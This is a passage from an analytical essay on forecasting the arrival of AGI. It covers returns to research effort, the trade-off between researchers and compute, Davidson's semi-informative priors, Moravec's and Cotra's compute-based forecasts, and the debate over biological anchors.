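Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the figures for the economy and found surprisingly weak evidence that measured effort affects productivity. Effort and productivity both rise so steadily that 67 years of data help only as much as about three independent years would in telling β and λ apart. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra research effort made no difference. That is hard to believe, and it is more likely that Bloom's team measured the wrong kind of effort. They divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings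 of educated men, which may be a poor guide to the research that raises productivity. Other critics had already argued that the results depend too much on what counts as research, especially for chips.

Erdil's team had its best software data on Stockfish, the chess program, for which they estimated β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39. They measured effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day, so it reflects experiments more than people. With that λ, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31 per cent. For other kinds of software, they measured effort by counting the authors who published on the subject.

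| Field | Returns to research (λ ÷ β) | Growth in effort for each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | 16x |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 2.3x |
| Linear programming | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 1.9x |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.6x |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.5x |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | 1.2x |

The right-hand column assumes that growth has settled into a steady pattern, and the ranges are 90 per cent intervals. The bottom four estimates are weak because each rests on a single figure for average progress over 4 to 21 years, so the researchers' starting assumptions strongly influence the result. Still, extra effort seems to produce much more progress in software research than in research across the economy as a whole.

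#### Returns at the leading AI companies

Only a rough calculation is available for AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute each triple every year, which gives returns of exactly 1. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, the highest recent estimate the paper lists, returns would be 2.1.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, so returns to research effort are above 1. They estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and they measure effort by the number of human researchers. This measure leaves out experimental compute, so it overstates the returns to researchers if some of the gains came from running more tests. The threshold of 1 will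 matter most if AI systems take over the research.

Dividing one growth rate by another can also give a very inaccurate estimate. For Stockfish, it gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the figure from the full analysis. The method works well only when both efficiency and effort have grown steadily for a long time, and the leading AI companies are too young for anyone to be sure that this condition holds.

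### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A company that cannot get enough chips might hire more researchers, who could design experiments more carefully and discard bad ideas before testing them. Whether this would work depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company will use ten times as much compute per researcher if the elasticity is 1, a hundred times as much if it is 2, and the same amount if it is zero.

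Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Their data cover 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind has figures for the whole period, and give 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, which leads to the equation:

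log(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Wages had risen sharply relative to the price of compute, and compute per employee had risen even faster. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), was 2.58, so researchers and compute looked like good substitutes.

A researcher studying a very large model may need experiments of nearly the same size, and these get more expensive as models grow even while each operation gets cheaper. An alternative version of the estimate therefore uses the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run as its input, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

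The result reverses because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Raw compute became cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it were replacing staff. Companies also spent a growing share on frontier-scale experiments even though these became more expensive, which makes sense only if they could not easily use more staff instead.

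| Data used | σ for raw compute | σ for frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the bottom row, the estimate for raw compute falls below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, so even the optimistic version depends on how one calculates prices. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe their results as similar in every test.

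#### Why the data cannot settle it

The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was stable, this barely affects the estimate for raw compute, because the equation's constant absorbs the ratio. But it badly weakens the estimate for frontier-scale experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company had enough compute for the same number of such experiments in every year. The model is supposed to measure the effect of that number, but the data contain no variation in it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

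The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The two sources may differ only in how they separate research from training.

Both versions have other problems. The headcounts include all staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements, and the companies were buying more compute for reasons unrelated to the price of researchers, such as a surge in investment. There is also some statistical evidence against the simple version. If that version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed its estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely.

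Whether researchers can substitute for compute depends largely on how much they can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size run, and good researchers can achieve a great deal with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods save little compute in small runs, which suggests that small tests often fail to predict full-size results. This makes it somewhat more likely that researchers and compute are complements, at least for major changes in design. Research taste would then be especially valuable, because someone who can guess which methods will work at full size needs fewer large tests.

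*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could get better evidence by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would hardly help but doubling both would double progress, the two are complements.

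#### The effect on arrival dates

The illustrative timetable, in which AGI arrives after 5.1 years, shows how much the answer matters. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency in this timetable triples each year because staff and experimental compute both triple, and that β and λ are both 1.

The calculation also depends on how much researchers contribute to research effort. If companies spend sensibly, an input's share of the cost is a reasonable guide to its contribution. According to one estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share and an elasticity of 1, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by 26 per cent.

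| What stops growing today | Years to AGI if elasticity is 1 | Years to AGI if elasticity is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Number of researchers | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Experimental compute | 6.5 | 7.2 |

A hiring freeze would cause a delay of about seven months if compute can partly replace researchers, and about two years if it cannot (an elasticity of substitution of zero). If the elasticity were as high as 2.58, the delay would be shorter than seven months. The zero-elasticity figures assume that companies have exactly the mix of staff and compute they need today. A company that already had more researchers than its chips could support could stop hiring for a while without being delayed.

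### DeepSeek and the price of talent

Whitfill and Wu treat all staff as equally able, so their estimates cannot show how much ability matters. DeepSeek is often cited as evidence that it matters a lot. American export rules kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese companies, yet DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones and reported training costs far below those of its rivals. Its engineers seem to have been very good at getting the most out of limited hardware.

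But several other things could explain the low cost. DeepSeek was repeating others' results, which is cheaper than achieving them first. Methods were improving everywhere, so any company that trained a comparable model a year later would have needed less compute. The cost of a final training run also leaves out the failed experiments that came before it. DeepSeek is good evidence that skilled people can save compute when they follow a leader, but much weaker evidence that they could have reached the frontier first with so few chips.

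Pay is a more direct sign of how much companies value ability. Press reports in 2025 put some of Meta's offers to leading AI researchers above $100 million. Taken at face value, these offers imply that Meta believed one person could be worth more than a hundred well-paid engineers. But a researcher can be valuable to a company without bringing AGI any closer, for example because she knows a rival's methods, can persuade talented friends to join her, or is no longer available to competitors.

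Large computing budgets also help to explain such offers. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. Someone whose judgement made that compute 1 per cent more productive would be worth about $90 million a year, even if she were only slightly better than the next candidate. Very high pay is therefore compatible with quite small differences in ability. If researchers and compute are complements, high pay is also to be expected, because good judgement about experiments becomes more valuable as companies buy more chips to run them on.

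## Time: what the passing years add

Chips, methods and researchers each help bring AGI closer, but it is less clear that the passage of time does. If every laboratory closed for ten years and nobody worked on AI elsewhere, AGI would be no nearer. Time may therefore be only a convenient way of measuring progress in the other three drivers.

A forecaster who says that extra years make AGI more likely could mean that researchers will make more attempts, or that later researchers will have more results to build on. She could also mean that the work takes serial time, because some steps must wait for others to finish.

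Serial time, meaning the time researchers have had to act on earlier results, is the only separate driver, because attempts and accumulated effort both follow from how many researchers and chips the field has each year. Two teams can have done the same amount of work on the same chips and still be at different stages because one has had longer to act on its own results.

### Counting years as attempts

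Most forecasters don't know the inputs exactly, and for them a count of years can be a useful substitute. The fullest attempt to forecast this way is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched AI as a research field. Once a year she hears how many researchers and how much compute the field has, and that AGI has not arrived, but nothing else about what AI can do. In 2021 she has to estimate how likely AGI is by the end of 2036. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

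Laplace's rule of succession is an old answer to such questions. Laplace illustrated it by asking how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has always risen so far. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). The 64 years from 1957 to 2020 all failed, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66, and the chance for the whole period from 2021 to 2036 is about 20 per cent.

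But the same rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of attempts and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. It also gives different answers depending on how long an attempt is assumed to last. The ten-year figure is 83 per cent for two-year attempts and 99 per cent for one-month attempts.

Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a number m, chosen so that the first attempt has a believable chance of success, 1/m. The hazard after n failures is then

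1 ÷ (m + n).

His preferred value of m is 300, which makes the hazard 1/364 for 2021, 1/365 for 2022 and so on. The chance that all 16 years to 2036 fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of success is the remaining 16/379, or 4.2 per cent. Counting 1956 itself as a failed year makes 65 failures and 16/380, which is also 4.2 per cent.

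### Choosing the chance of the first attempt

The answer depends more on m than on anything else. Davidson looked for it in the record of other ambitious projects.

| Comparison | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | at least 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 |
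| Other ambitious technologies under development in 2020 | at most 1/100 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

He put most weight on the top row, which is based on 11 successful projects that took a median of 75 years. People remember successes better than failures, so it is more cautious to assume that AGI is harder than the list suggests. A first-year chance of 1/300 implies a 50% chance of success within 299 years.

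In the second row, only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions count as comparable changes. The third row is a check on the method. If scientists are trying to build ten such technologies, a high chance for each would imply far more breakthroughs than anyone expects.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three. He prefers a first-year chance of between 1/1000 and 1/100, which implies a 1.5 to 8.9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

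### What failure teaches

Each year brings another chance for AGI to arrive, but each year that ends without it is evidence that AGI is hard, which lowers the estimated chance that it arrives the following year.

The size of the second effect depends on how optimistic the forecaster was initially. The table applies Davidson's formula to the first 16 years of AI research and to 2021–2036.

| Chance in the first year | 1957–1972, before any failures | 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
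|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years without AGI barely change the estimate of a forecaster who expected it to take centuries. Davidson concludes that decades of failure are a good reason to doubt very high probabilities of AGI by 2036, but don't justify an estimate below about 5 per cent. Anyone with a lower estimate must have thought AGI very hard from the start or be relying on other evidence. Counting each failure twice in his formula, which suits a forecaster who was less sure at the start how hard AGI would be, lowers the 4.2 per cent estimate only to 3.6 per cent.

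Greater early optimism can even lead to a lower forecast now. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. If she expected a 1/10 chance of success each year if AGI is possible, the long failure since then raises her probability of impossibility to 67 per cent and leaves her probability of AGI by 2036 at 5.9 per cent. If she had expected only a 1/100 chance each year, her probability of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3 per cent.

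The probability of AGI by a fixed date also falls as the date approaches, if AGI has not arrived. With a first-year chance of 1/300, eight more years without AGI, to the end of 2028, would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.1 per cent. Nearly all of that fall comes from having only eight years left, rather than from the new evidence that AGI is hard.

### Counting researchers or compute

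Counting attempts by calendar year gives 1960, when AI had a handful of researchers, the same weight as 2020. Davidson instead counts an attempt each time total research to date grows by a fixed percentage. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then counts as the same number of attempts as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This fits the equation for new ideas with β above zero, where each further percentage gain takes more work. It also means that a field has to keep growing to make attempts at a constant rate.

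To translate this into calendar years, he assumed that the comparisons in the first table describe fields growing at a typical 4.3 per cent a year, so that growth of 4.3 per cent is one attempt. AI papers had been growing at about 11 per cent a year. That is ln 1.11 ÷ ln 1.043, or about 2.5 attempts a year, which makes 160 failures by 2020 and 40 more attempts by 2036:

40 ÷ (300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 8.0 per cent.

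With 2.5 times as many attempts a year, the probability roughly doubles. The increase is less than 2.5-fold because the field has also failed more often.

*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's summary of the longer work, treats a 1 per cent increase in researchers as equal to a 5 per cent increase in the compute of the largest training run. The 5 comes from Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in efficiency, which took about as long as one doubling of total research. One attempt is then a rise in compute of a little over 20 per cent, so each order of magnitude contains about 11 attempts.

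Davidson started the count at the compute that one dollar would buy in 1956. Compute grew by 17.7 orders of magnitude from there to GPT-3 in 2020, which counts as about 194 failed attempts. If the largest run in 2036 cost $100 million, compute would grow by a further 3.3 orders of magnitude and the chance of AGI would be 7 per cent. If it cost $100 billion, the chance would be 12 per cent. His central estimate for compute is higher, at 15 per cent, because he averaged these results with others based on the computing done by brains or by evolution. Some of those leave out all failures before the last few years.

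| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are probabilities of AGI by 2036. To combine the three counts, Davidson gave each an initial weight of 30 per cent and gave the remaining 10 per cent to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any count that implied a high probability of AGI by 2020. The combined probability is 8 per cent by 2036 (range 1 to 18 per cent) and 20 per cent by 2100 (range 5 to 35 per cent).

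#### When growth outweighs failure

The yearly hazard falls under steady exponential growth, because the number of attempts stays the same every year and each has a slightly lower chance of success than the last. The hazard rises only if the number of attempts a year grows by a percentage larger than the hazard itself. When the hazard is low, this takes little growth. In the researcher count, the hazard was about 0.5 per cent a year in 2020, so attempts would have to increase by only a little more than 0.5 per cent a year.

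This has happened with compute. Between 1956 and 2020, compute supplied about three attempts a year. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest known run of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26, a rise of 3.2 orders of magnitude. That rise amounts to roughly 35 attempts in five years, nearly as many as Davidson's $100 million forecast allowed over its full sixteen years.

By the end of 2025 the chance per attempt had fallen from 1/300 to 1/529. But at seven attempts a year, the yearly chance is 1.3 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent in 1957. If that pace lasts until 2036, this version of the calculation gives a 13 per cent chance of AGI in those eleven years. If growth in inputs slows and the pace drops back to three attempts a year, the chance is 6 per cent.

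### Objections to the count

The start date looks arbitrary. Davidson considered 2000, about when he thinks a machine with the brain's computing power first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. With a first-year chance of 1/300, starting in 2000 gives 4.8 per cent and starting in 1650 gives 2.3 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for 1956. One could even start in 5000 BC, since people have always wanted to save themselves work, and get 0.2 per cent. Davidson replies that a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a year does now. If each year counts in proportion to its progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to only 139 attempts, and the result is 3.1 per cent. The last column of the table shows that the start date matters much more for an optimist.

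AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", and a commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide that Epoch AI published in 2022, called the model useless for that reason. But changing the length of a trial barely moves the forecast, because Davidson sets the first trial's chance of success together with its length. Switching from years to months means more trials, each with a smaller chance.

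The assumption that every attempt has the same chance is harder to accept. If AGI needs several breakthroughs, the chance should be close to zero until most of them have happened. Davidson tested a version with ten steps, at most one of which researchers can complete in a year, and kept the chance of AGI within the first century the same as before. The hazard was much lower than the simple model's in the early decades, overtook it after about 50 years, and then stayed within a factor of two of it. The two are this close because neither model includes information about how many steps remain. Someone who knew that five steps remained would estimate a much lower chance of AGI in the next few years.

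No reply fully solves the problem of choosing comparisons. Reviewers suggested adding ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would lower the estimate. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson conceded that his estimate might instead be too low, because knowing that AGI had not arrived may have led him to choose too low a chance of success in the first year. The widest range of first-year chances he thought defensible, 1/3000 to 1/50, gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of between 0.5 and 12 per cent.

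The method's most serious limitation is that it deliberately ignores how capable AI already is. The person in isolation would give the same forecast whether the best AI could barely hold a conversation or was doing most of a programmer's job. Davidson agrees that current capabilities may be the most important evidence there is, and he offers his result as a starting point for people to adjust. In 2021 he thought visible progress was a reason to lower the near-term figures, because AI was plainly not close to AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 reduces his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent, but this correction keeps his old forecasts of compute growth, which now look too low. Visible progress can also raise the estimate, and a forecaster in 2026 who ignored it would be leaving out most of what she knows.

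### Steps that cannot overlap

Serial time sets a minimum on how long a project takes. Suppose a project needs four years of steps that must follow one another, plus 20 team-years of work that any number of teams can share. Five teams would finish in eight years and ten teams in six. A hundred teams would still need 4.2 years, and no number of teams could finish in less than four.

Some of these steps are physical. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, a chip factory also takes years, and a frontier training run can last many months. More money can pay for several of these projects at once, but a developer still can't study a model before its training run has finished.

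Other steps depend on knowledge. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that adding people can barely speed up sequential progress, and that many new AI researchers scale up or vary existing ideas instead of looking for different ones. Sandberg has similar doubts about large teams. The argument is based on reasoning about how research works rather than on measurements, and nobody has a good estimate of how many sequential steps separate current systems from AGI.

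Counting attempts in compute ignores serial time, so a thousandfold rise in compute counts as 33 attempts whether it takes five years or fifty. If researchers need time to learn what each larger model can do and what to change in the next, attempts made over five years are probably worth less than the same number spread over fifty. For that reason alone, the 13 per cent figure is too high.

### Hardware that waited for a method

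Even when there is enough hardware for a system, somebody still has to build it. The rise of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, gives some idea of how long that can take.

GPT-3's training compute cost about $4.6 million in 2020. Computing had become about 1.5 times cheaper each year since 1956. At that rate, a project with a billion dollars could have bought the same compute about 14 years earlier, around 2006. Nobody did, and there was little reason to, because the transformer did not exist until 2017 and there were no results from smaller models to indicate that such a large one would be worth the money.

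About 11 of those 14 years passed before the method appeared, and the other three passed between the method and the system. The work in those three years was largely sequential. OpenAI first trained two smaller GPT models, and their results justified spending more. Across the field, spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012, when AlexNet appeared, and 2018. Cheaper chips made that growth possible, but developers were mostly raising their spending towards what they could already have afforded.

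The dates are rough, since a machine from 2006 would also have lacked suitable software and enough digital text. Turchin is also right that researchers could not test many ideas from the 1990s until better hardware arrived, because they had university budgets and not a billion dollars.

Leading developers already spend heavily on compute, so a lack of funding is less likely to delay a new system by a decade. A missing method could still delay it that long. If the methods are ready, the remaining delay is the time needed to build the data centre and to train and refine the model, probably a year or more.

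A one-year delay matters mainly for the earliest dates. In the illustrative timetable with fast compute growth, AGI is equally likely to need any number of extra orders of magnitude of compute, up to twelve. A one-year delay then halves the chance of AGI within two years, from 20 to 10 per cent. It lowers the five-year chance from 49 to 39 per cent and the ten-year chance from 98 to 88 per cent.

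## Forecasts that compare available computing power with a requirement

In counting attempts, Davidson deliberately ignores how much computing power AGI would take. Other forecasts start by estimating that requirement. The forecaster then projects how much computing power developers will have in each future year and finds the first year in which they will have enough. The illustrative timetable used this method with an invented gap of six orders of magnitude. A real forecast needs evidence for the size of the gap. Since nobody has built AGI, forecasters have mostly turned to the human brain, the only general intelligence they can study.

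### Moravec's brain-equivalent computer

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. He used it to estimate that the whole brain does the equivalent of about 10^13 computer operations per second. He then extended the historical trend in computing and concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

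Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Even Yudkowsky, who rejects Moravec's method, says the forecast was almost exactly right and that the hardware arrived in 2008. But human-level AI did not arrive with it, and people still disagree about whether Moravec said it would.

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay portrays Moravec as predicting "strong AI", an older term for roughly the same thing as AGI, for about 2010. Shulman and Christiano think this misreads him. The book gives 2010 as the date for the supercomputer, and a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" points to 2028. Another reader who checked the book concluded that even the 40 years referred to the computing power of a personal computer. The only date this reader found for machines overtaking people in every important way was within 50 years, or by 2038.

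The later dates fit the text better. However, Moravec seems to have thought that hardware would determine when intelligent machines arrived. He wrote that a thousandfold error in his conversion from neurons to computations would shift "the predicted arrival time of fully intelligent machines" by only 20 years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so he was assuming that computing power doubles every two years and that intelligent machines arrive as soon as the hardware is powerful enough.

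Ten years later, Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. One defender reads this as a forecast of when serious research could begin, with intelligent machines to follow after an unstated delay.

Moravec also left training out of his requirement. He estimated the computing a brain does while it is working. This was natural in 1988, when a programmer wrote a chess program and then ran it without training it. Hardly anyone imagined that training a system could take millions of times more computing than using it. A machine running at 10^13 operations per second would have needed about 950 years to train GPT-3.

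### The Uncertain Future

Moravec used a single figure for the brain and so got a single date for each kind of computer. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented a web application, The Uncertain Future, that replaced such figures with probability distributions. Users drew separate distributions for questions such as how long Moore's law would last, how much computation a model of the brain would need, and how likely a nuclear war or other major disruption was. They also estimated the chance that people would find ways to enhance human intelligence and so speed up science, an unusual form of the skill driver. The program combined their answers into a distribution of dates for human-level AI.

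Experts' estimates appeared beside the questions, so a user who knew nothing about nuclear risk could use those estimates and concentrate on the topics she did know. Two users who disagreed about AI could compare their answers to see where they differed.

Rayhawk and colleagues report that the future many users had thought most likely turned out to have less than half of their total probability, because it depended on several uncertain guesses all being right.

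The designers fixed which quantities affected which others. A user who thought the brain's computation was irrelevant to the date of AI could enter a very wide distribution for it but could not remove it from the model. The paper forecasts no date of its own that could be checked.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She forecast transformative AI rather than AGI, and estimated when a developer could first afford to train it. Building it would take somewhat longer.

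Unlike Moravec, Cotra expressed the requirement as training compute. She made six estimates of how much a developer would need with 2020 methods, each based on a different comparison to biology, or "anchor". She assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce each requirement.

| Anchor | Comparison | Median requirement (FLOP) | Time for algorithms to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing a brain does while a person grows up | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
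| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 3 years |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, tasks lasting up to years | 10^38 | 2 years |
| Evolution | Computing by all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 2 years |

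The "horizon" is how long a model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. It matters because the model has to run for that long on every training example. With rounded figures, a brain-sized network that uses 10^16 FLOP per second and learns from 10^13 examples of 100 seconds each needs

10^16 × 10^13 × 100 = 10^31 FLOP.

If each example takes a day, the result is nearly 10^34.

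Cotra gave most of the weight to the brain-sized networks. Overall, she thought 10^35 FLOP had about an even chance of being enough with 2020 methods.

She then projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, she assumed effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, which leaves 2.8 for cheaper chips and higher spending together.

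The resulting distribution was wide. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay by Alexander, gives her probabilities for transformative AI as 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

In 2022 Cotra brought her median date for transformative AI forward to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 35 per cent by 2036. She said the change came mostly from further thought and conversation rather than from events. She has since given a considerably weaker milestone a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and 50 per cent by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model put the chance of transformative AI at about 5 per cent by 2028 and 10 per cent by 2032.

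### Changing one assumption at a time

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose the requirement is exactly 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so the gap was 11.5 orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year covers 0.556 of an order of magnitude annually:

11.5 ÷ 0.556 = 20.7 years.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the row that combines the two faster growth rates. Both rates are the retrospective's figures for recent years.

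| Change | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6x | 20.7 | 2041 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6x a year, not 2.8x | 4.7x | 17.2 | 2037 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, not 1.3x | 8.3x | 12.5 | 2033 |
| Both faster rates | 10.8x | 11.2 | 2031 |
| Requirement is ten times lower | 3.6x | 18.9 | 2039 |
| Requirement is 10^31 (short horizon) | 3.6x | 13.5 | 2034 |
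| Requirement is 10^38 (long horizon) | 3.6x | 26.1 | 2046 |

The first date is 11 years earlier than Cotra's median. Closing the same gap by 2052 would take average growth of only 2.3 times a year, so she evidently did not expect the fast early growth to last. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the dates.

Updating Cotra's estimate for algorithms moves the date most here because that estimate was furthest from the later measurements. The requirement would have to be about 35,000 times lower to bring the date forward by the same eight years.

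An error of that size in the requirement is quite possible, since Cotra's own medians span 13 orders of magnitude. Such errors shift the forecast less when growth is faster. The difference between the short and long horizons is almost 13 years at 3.6-fold growth but only seven at 10.8-fold. Seven years is still a large error when the whole wait is about eleven, so Astral Codex Ten goes a little too far in arguing that the choice of anchor hardly matters compared with the rate of algorithmic progress.

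### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the whole procedure is unsound. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about algorithms and cognition, and a function that gives the computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the computing power, but they have no good graph of the knowledge and know almost nothing about the function. An error in any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast, so a good graph of computing power cannot make it reliable by itself.

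He accepts the direction of the rule. The amount of available hardware keeps rising and the amount AGI requires keeps falling as knowledge accumulates, so there will eventually be enough.

AI in 2007 shows why the unknown function matters. That year the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. Nobody then had a standard way to get much better results by putting much more computing into one model. A forecaster who knew exactly how chips would improve would not have known that deep learning would soon make the extra hardware useful.

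Yudkowsky also argues that the brain is a poor guide to how much computing power AGI will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. They use computation differently too, so he sees no reason to expect the first AGI to need a similar amount. The comparison with energy goes too far, because extra training compute has regularly made AI models more capable, while extra watts help only by powering more computation. One reader replied that researchers could learn something about how brain computation converts to machine computation by checking how much computing past systems needed to match people at various tasks.

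Cotra's model already allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that the computing requirement halves over a fixed period. Yudkowsky thought this decline was much too slow and too smooth to describe real discoveries. He argued that the same rate, applied to the past, implies that a team with the technology of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. Cotra answered that her requirement for a given year assumes a strong team with perhaps two to five years to develop its approach and as much money as it needs. Under those conditions, she thought a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computing power, though she was unsure how much more.

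#### Shulman and Kosoy

Shulman replied that forecasts based on inputs do fairly well by the low standards of technology forecasting. He said they should use compute, labour and time, but put compute first because it has changed most. Periods when compute or labour changed without the other help show which matters more, as when ordinary chips stopped getting faster at the old rate or when researchers gained access to graphics processors. There are also data on whether compute or labour better predicts the results of individual papers. Shulman thought this evidence, along with tests such as the chess comparison, indicated that hardware accounted for the larger share of progress.

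Kosoy, who doubted that hardware deserved so much credit, also objected to using biology. If Shulman's side is right that researchers soon find a nearly optimal algorithm for whatever hardware they have, the brain's computing power would be an upper limit on the requirement, because researchers with that much hardware should do at least as well as evolution did. But it is unclear which figure to use. Computers had already passed Moravec's estimate without producing human-level AI, the lifetime anchor gives a very early date, and the evolution anchor gives a late one.

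This argument does not support Cotra's decision to put most of her weight on a brain-sized network trained by current methods. Those methods might stop improving as they scale, and the methods that replace them might need a completely different amount of computing. Mark Xu suggested still measuring the requirement as the computing needed with 2020 methods, and assuming that better algorithms steadily reduce it. Kosoy asked what that could mean if no realistic amount of computing would produce transformative AI with 2020 methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who uses a version of Cotra's model, answered that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough. Kosoy replied that she had not asked how much, and that she still saw no reason to believe the brain-sized anchor.

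#### Karnofsky's response

Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, objected that Yudkowsky had portrayed Cotra's report as assuming that transformative AI would come from current machine-learning methods. Karnofsky distinguished between pinpointing a date and bounding it. If a known method would succeed by some date, transformative AI is unlikely to arrive much later than that, though a better method could produce it sooner.

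The best defence of Cotra's procedure is that it gives a rough latest date for AI's arrival. Such a date is useful to someone who thinks AI is centuries away, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between 2030 and 2045. It also holds only if the known method would work at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. AI models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which is evidence against his view, although developers changed their methods as well as adding compute.

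Yudkowsky conceded that his claim that the brain comparison gives almost no information about dates was separate from his claim that Cotra's dates were too late. The second claim came from his own view of AI, in which three decades are long enough for researchers to find a method that needs much less computing power than the one she had assumed.

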